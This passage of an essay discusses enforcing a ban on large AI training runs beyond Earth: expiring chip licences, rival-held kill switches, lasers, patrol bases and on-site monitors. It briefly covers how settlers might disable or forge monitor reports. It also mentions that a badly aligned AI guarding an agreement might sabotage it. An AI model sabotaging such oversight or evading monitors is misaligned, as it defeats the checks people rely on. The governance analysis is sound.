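The Sun is a bigger problem than the distance. About every 26 months, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, and NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft for around two weeks. A settlement on daily licences would lose the use of its computers each time unless a relay satellite could pass signals around the Sun. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken link, and one variant of the design uses month-long licences.

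Enforcers who can refuse to renew a chip licence have to wait for it to expire, but they don't have to travel to the project. In the 3-month case, they took 1 month to detect the project and 1 month for the other steps. If they then refused to renew a 30-day licence that had only just begun, the chips would stop at about the time the project finished. With weekly licences, the chips would stop about three weeks earlier, and a project near Neptune would get only 4 hours more than one on Earth.

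Licences also limit how much a project could do before anyone noticed. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s 29 days, so a monthly licence would be just long enough to complete it. A weekly licence would cover less than a quarter of the run. The authority would still need some way to check what the chips were doing before it renewed a licence, or the project could continue the run under the next one.

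### What the licences depend on

No one could use this system today. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button turns off AI, partly because powerful systems run across many computers. Companies are instead building layers of tools that spot suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and shut down the resources they need.

Switches built into the chips are further off. Ansari (2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would most need, including built-in enforcement, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme that began in 2027 would therefore finish between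 about 2032 and 2035, presumably before anyone could make advanced chips off Earth. Ansari warns that the opportunity is still closing, because chip-making is spreading to more companies and countries.

Older chips would have no switches, and a ban would probably have to keep them on Earth. If 9% of them failed each year, half would be gone in a little over seven years.

Ansari also argues that enforcers should not expect tamper-proof chips. A more realistic standard is the one nuclear inspectors use, which requires tampering to leave visible evidence. This is sensible on Earth, where an inspector can look at the chip next week. On a moon of Saturn, it might be years before anybody saw the evidence, so the licences would work much better with an inspector or monitoring device already at the site.

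*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says that a trusted authority must control licence renewal and could deliver licences digitally or on physical media. Only digital delivery would be useful to a distant settlement. The authority would have great power over people whose air and water depended on computers. A fair arrangement might run life-support systems on small clusters that need no licence, so that a mistaken refusal to renew could stop a factory but would not kill anyone.

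### Kill switches held by a rival

The AI Futures Project proposes letting each side control the licences for its rival's chips. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo describes American chips that work only while China keeps sending them a code, and Chinese chips that need one from the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could shut down the data centres the other had added during the slowdown, so neither could use the extra chips to race ahead.

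A kill switch has an advantage over an expedition, which might lose its legal authority halfway to Saturn if the coalition broke up. The chips stop working when the codes stop arriving, even if nobody is left to enforce anything. This could matter a good deal, because *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the co-authors, reports an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years.

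Kokotajlo accepts that governments might not trust such a switch, since someone could have found a way to hack it. A deliberately crude alternative is for the United States to put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and for China to put its own in Canada. Kokotajlo recommends using both the switch and the foreign sites. The same idea could help in space, where a treaty might allow large data centres only near an enforcement base. Restricting where people put their computers would often be easier than sending enforcers everywhere.

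Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that the switches would work when needed. The "dry tinder" is the extra chips, which would make a runaway burst of AI progress much faster. According to the essay, computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes the burst about 5 times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and about 15 hours in 2040.

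At that speed, light lag would matter. Evidence from Neptune takes about 4 hours to reach Earth, and the last code already on its way takes another 4 hours to arrive. More than half of the 15 hours would therefore pass even if someone on Earth acted instantly. For Mars, the delay would be 45 minutes at most. A small hidden project could not move nearly that fast, but a large legal data centre in the outer solar system might, if one ever existed.

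Forethought worries most about whether anyone would use the switch. If China shut down American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return, along with much of its economy. Kokotajlo replies that the damage should be severe, so that governments use the switch only to prevent something they fear more, and not in ordinary trade disputes. They may well use it in a clear emergency, but a government that was unsure might hesitate for days. Forethought suggests programming reliable AI systems to respond to violations without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance to correct a mistake.

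### Beams

A laser could reach a site at the speed of light without anyone's cooperation. The problem is that a beam spreads out as it travels. Even with a perfect mirror, the width of the bright spot at the target is about:

spot width = 2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width

The spot therefore widens in proportion to distance. Take an infrared laser with a wavelength of one millionth of a metre and a mirror 10 metres across, somewhat wider than the James Webb Space Telescope's. For Mars at 1.5 AU, the spot width is:

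2.44 × 10^−6 m × 2.24 × 10^11 m ÷ 10 m = about 55,000 m, or 55 km

At Jupiter, 5.2 AU away, the beam would be 190 km wide. A one-gigawatt laser, as powerful as a large power station, would deliver about 0.4 watts per square metre to Mars and 0.03 to Jupiter. Sunlight delivers 590 and 50, so the laser would be far too weak to damage the project.

The laser would need a mirror 5.5 km across to narrow the spot to 100 metres at Mars, and one 19 km across to do the same at Jupiter. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has warned that giant lasers might one day hit targets across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. He adds that the outer solar system is too far away for anything like an instant strike. A beam would take about 4 hours to reach Neptune.

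That delay would not matter against a stationary building. But a beam that could burn solar panels would do little to computers under a few metres of rock. Like a high-speed impact, it would also give enforcers no chance to search the site first. A laser that could destroy a data centre on Mars could also destroy a Martian town, so settlers would have good reason to object.

### Patrol bases

Enforcers could shorten the journey by starting closer. This is fairly easy around a planet. A trip between Io and Callisto, the innermost and outermost of Jupiter's four large moons, takes about four days on the route that uses the least fuel, while a standard flight from Earth takes 2.7 years. One base could therefore cover all four moons in time to stop even a 3-month project. Mars would also need only one or two bases.

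The asteroid belt is much harder, because its objects are spread around the whole Sun. A craft that travels at 20 km/s covers about 156 million km in 90 days, or 1.04 AU. If bases form a ring around the Sun, each can cover that distance in both directions. The number needed is:

number of bases = (2π × radius of ring) ÷ (2 × speed × travel time)

For a ring at 2.7 AU, in the middle of the belt, the circumference is 17 AU and each base covers 2.08 AU of it, so enforcers need about 8 bases. The next table gives the number of bases for other speeds and times. The allowances of 30 and 243 days come from the 3-month and 18-month cases.

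| Time allowed for travel | Bases at 20 km/s | Bases at 5 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25 | 98 |
| 90 days | 8 | 33 |
| 243 days | 3 | 12 |

The slower speed, 5 km/s, is the realistic one for now. A craft has to stop as well as start, so cruising at 20 km/s takes 40 km/s of delta-v. A chemical rocket would need a starting mass of more than 7,000 tonnes for each tonne it delivered at that speed, compared with about 9 tonnes at 5 km/s.

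These figures are for a thin ring, but the real belt is about 1.2 AU wide. A base in the middle uses part of its range to reach the inner or outer edge, which leaves less for travelling around the ring. Covering the outer edge at 3.3 AU takes 11 bases instead of 8.

Many asteroids also have tilted orbits that carry them above and below the plane of the ring. An asteroid at the outer edge with a tilt of 10 degrees rises almost 0.6 AU out of the plane, and covering it at its highest point raises the number of bases needed to 14. With a tilt of 20 degrees, it would rise 1.1 AU, beyond the 90-day range of any base in the plane.

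Enforcers could not get by with fewer bases by placing them only near inhabited asteroids, because objects closer to the Sun orbit faster and the bases would drift away from the settlements. An object at 2.1 AU takes 3 years to orbit the Sun, one at 2.7 AU takes 4.4 and one at 3.3 AU takes 6. A base at 2.7 AU that started in line with a settlement at 3.3 AU would be 21 degrees ahead of it after a year and on the opposite side of the Sun after eight or nine. The enforcers would need a full ring of bases, or a base on the settlement's own asteroid. Their craft would also have to match the target's speed and orbital tilt, which adds a few kilometres per second to the delta-v.

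A base for each settlement would be better value than a full ring while there were only a few settlements, especially if hidden projects needed a settlement's power and repair staff. A full ring would make sense if people or machines had spread so widely that a project could be almost anywhere.

The Outer Space Treaty would restrict who could run the bases. Article IV forbids military bases on celestial bodies, but it allows military personnel to do peaceful work there and does not forbid crewed stations in orbit. A civilian inspectorate would avoid most of this problem. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* argues more generally that risks between planets call for new regulatory institutions that go beyond current national and international law.

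### A monitor at every site

A monitor that is already on site can respond fastest. In August 2026, Forethought proposed something like this for other star systems. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules wherever the probe settles. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a minimal state that protects people and property and does little else.

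The rules would forbid settlers from seizing other people's share of space, doing anything that might destroy the universe, or causing suffering on an enormous scale. To enforce them, the nightwatchman would monitor industrial growth and audit computer use. It would have to stay powerful enough to win any fight in its star system. It would also stop new probes from leaving without a copy of itself, and accept changes to the rules from legitimate authorities elsewhere. Settlers could govern themselves in everything else.

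Forethought took the idea from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*, which briefly mentions that probes might carry such an AI to protect property rights. Others had already suggested similar ideas. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes such an AI for Earth that would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and rival superintelligences, and notes that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were working on a very similar idea in 2022.

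Much of the design would be unnecessary inside the solar system. A nightwatchman at another star has to resolve every emergency by itself, but a monitor near Neptune could cut the power to a suspect data centre, send its evidence to Earth and wait for a decision, which could arrive in under 9 hours.

False alarms would then do little harm. In the earlier example, 50 settlements had 30 false alarms a year, an average of 0.6 each. If Earth answered at once, a settlement near Neptune would lose about 5 hours of computing a year. If officials took a week over each case, it would lose about 4 days. Either loss would be inconvenient, but far better than receiving an expedition by mistake.

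The monitor could also be much less intelligent than Forethought's version, which must be able to defeat any superintelligence that settlers might build. Under a ban, a monitor has to act before a project reaches the danger threshold, when it faces only people and ordinary software. A sealed device that measured power use, counted chips and could open a circuit breaker might be enough for a small outpost. Larger settlements could have human inspectors as well.

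The rule about copies applies almost unchanged within the solar system. A settlement on Mars that sent a ship to the asteroid belt would have to put a monitor on board, and launch inspectors would check that it had. Forethought argues that the first capable probe must not leave before its nightwatchman is ready, because a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up or might be too weak to take control. In the solar system, a monitor sent later could usually still arrive, but only after the kind of long journey that having a monitor on board is meant to avoid.

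A monitor that checked its data centre every day could stop a 3-month project with almost 3 months left, at Neptune as easily as on Earth, but only where someone had installed it. If inspectors missed one ship in a thousand, the chance of at least one unmonitored ship after 2,000 departures would be 86%. Patrols and telescopes would still have to look for any sites founded by unmonitored ships.

### Objections to resident monitors

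Settlers might capture the monitor, or its makers might use it to rule the settlers. Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, because surveillance built to find terrorists can also find dissidents. Forethought expects that engineers will eventually be able to prove that an AI system does only its assigned job, and would probably oppose the whole proposal if this proved impossible.

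*A night-watchman ASI* suggests dividing the work among three systems. One would decide what to do, another would check that the decision was within the rules, and a third would carry it out. China and the United States might also each build one to oversee the other. A reader doubted that this would settle much, since powerful countries have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when such judges were available.

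Enforcers in the solar system can also combine monitors with licences. The monitor could send Earth a signed report each week, and Earth would renew the chips' licences only after receiving it. Settlers who disabled the monitor would lose the use of their computers within a week or two. They might forge the reports, but they would have to do so convincingly for as long as the project lasted.

A flaw shared by all the monitors could be worse than the capture of one, because it could leave every settlement unprotected at the same time. Forethought considers using several designs, but notes that this raises the chance that at least one is faulty.

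Suppose each monitor design has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If all 50 settlements use the same design, there is a 5% chance that none of them is protected. If five designs cover ten settlements each, there is almost no chance that all five fail, but a 23% chance that at least one does. If a single failure would defeat the ban, using five designs this way is worse than using one. A better approach would be to install three different monitors at every site and let any one of them cut the power. If flaws were independent, the chance that all three designs were flawed would be about 1 in 8,000. Engineers tend to make similar mistakes, so the real chance would be higher. There would also be about three times as many false alarms.

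Another worry is that the rules could become permanent, and Forethought accepts that its proposal would lock something in for a very long time. A code that was too broad or too hard to change might block moral progress, while people could find ways around one that was too narrow. The essay recommends long reflection before anyone fixes the rules, and suggests nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted too far apart for their inhabitants to harm one another. *A night-watchman ASI* proposes letting the major powers amend or retire the system by consensus, under a text that does not name today's powers.

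Under a consensus rule, a country that benefited from the monitors could block their removal forever. In the solar system, it would be safer to give the monitors an expiry date. They might shut down unless their mandate was renewed every ten years. A single deadlocked negotiation could then end the ban, so inspectors would need enough warning before the deadline to take over.

The loss of privacy would be real in a place where one data centre might hold everyone's messages and medical records. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers a similar complaint about *AI 2040* by pointing out that the plan mainly regulates specialised chips. An H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody's phone or laptop contains one. This answer is good for most people on Earth but weaker for a small outpost, where everyone would probably depend on the regulated machines.

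Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, which inspectors could check by looking at the cables without reading any code. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry the text that a finished model writes, but not the much larger exchanges that training requires. Under a strict ban the groups would have to be smaller, because 128 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months, while 16 would need 5 years.

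Perhaps the most obvious objection to Forethought's plan is that it uses superintelligent AI to prevent dangerous AI. Nobody can build a safe nightwatchman without knowing how to build a superintelligence safely, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a badly aligned AI assigned to protect an agreement might sabotage it. *A night-watchman ASI* avoids the problem by assuming that researchers have more or less learned to make AI trustworthy, but if they had, most of the reason for the ban would be gone, as with containment.

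For a ban within the solar system, the best reply is to keep the monitor simple. Circuit breakers, chip counters and expiring licences need no advanced AI, and people on Earth can make the difficult decisions. But inspectors could not rely on such equipment to control a system that had already crossed the threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect many of today's verification methods to fail against very capable AI, and hardware is slow to replace, particularly at Neptune. A simple monitor would therefore have to catch the project early.
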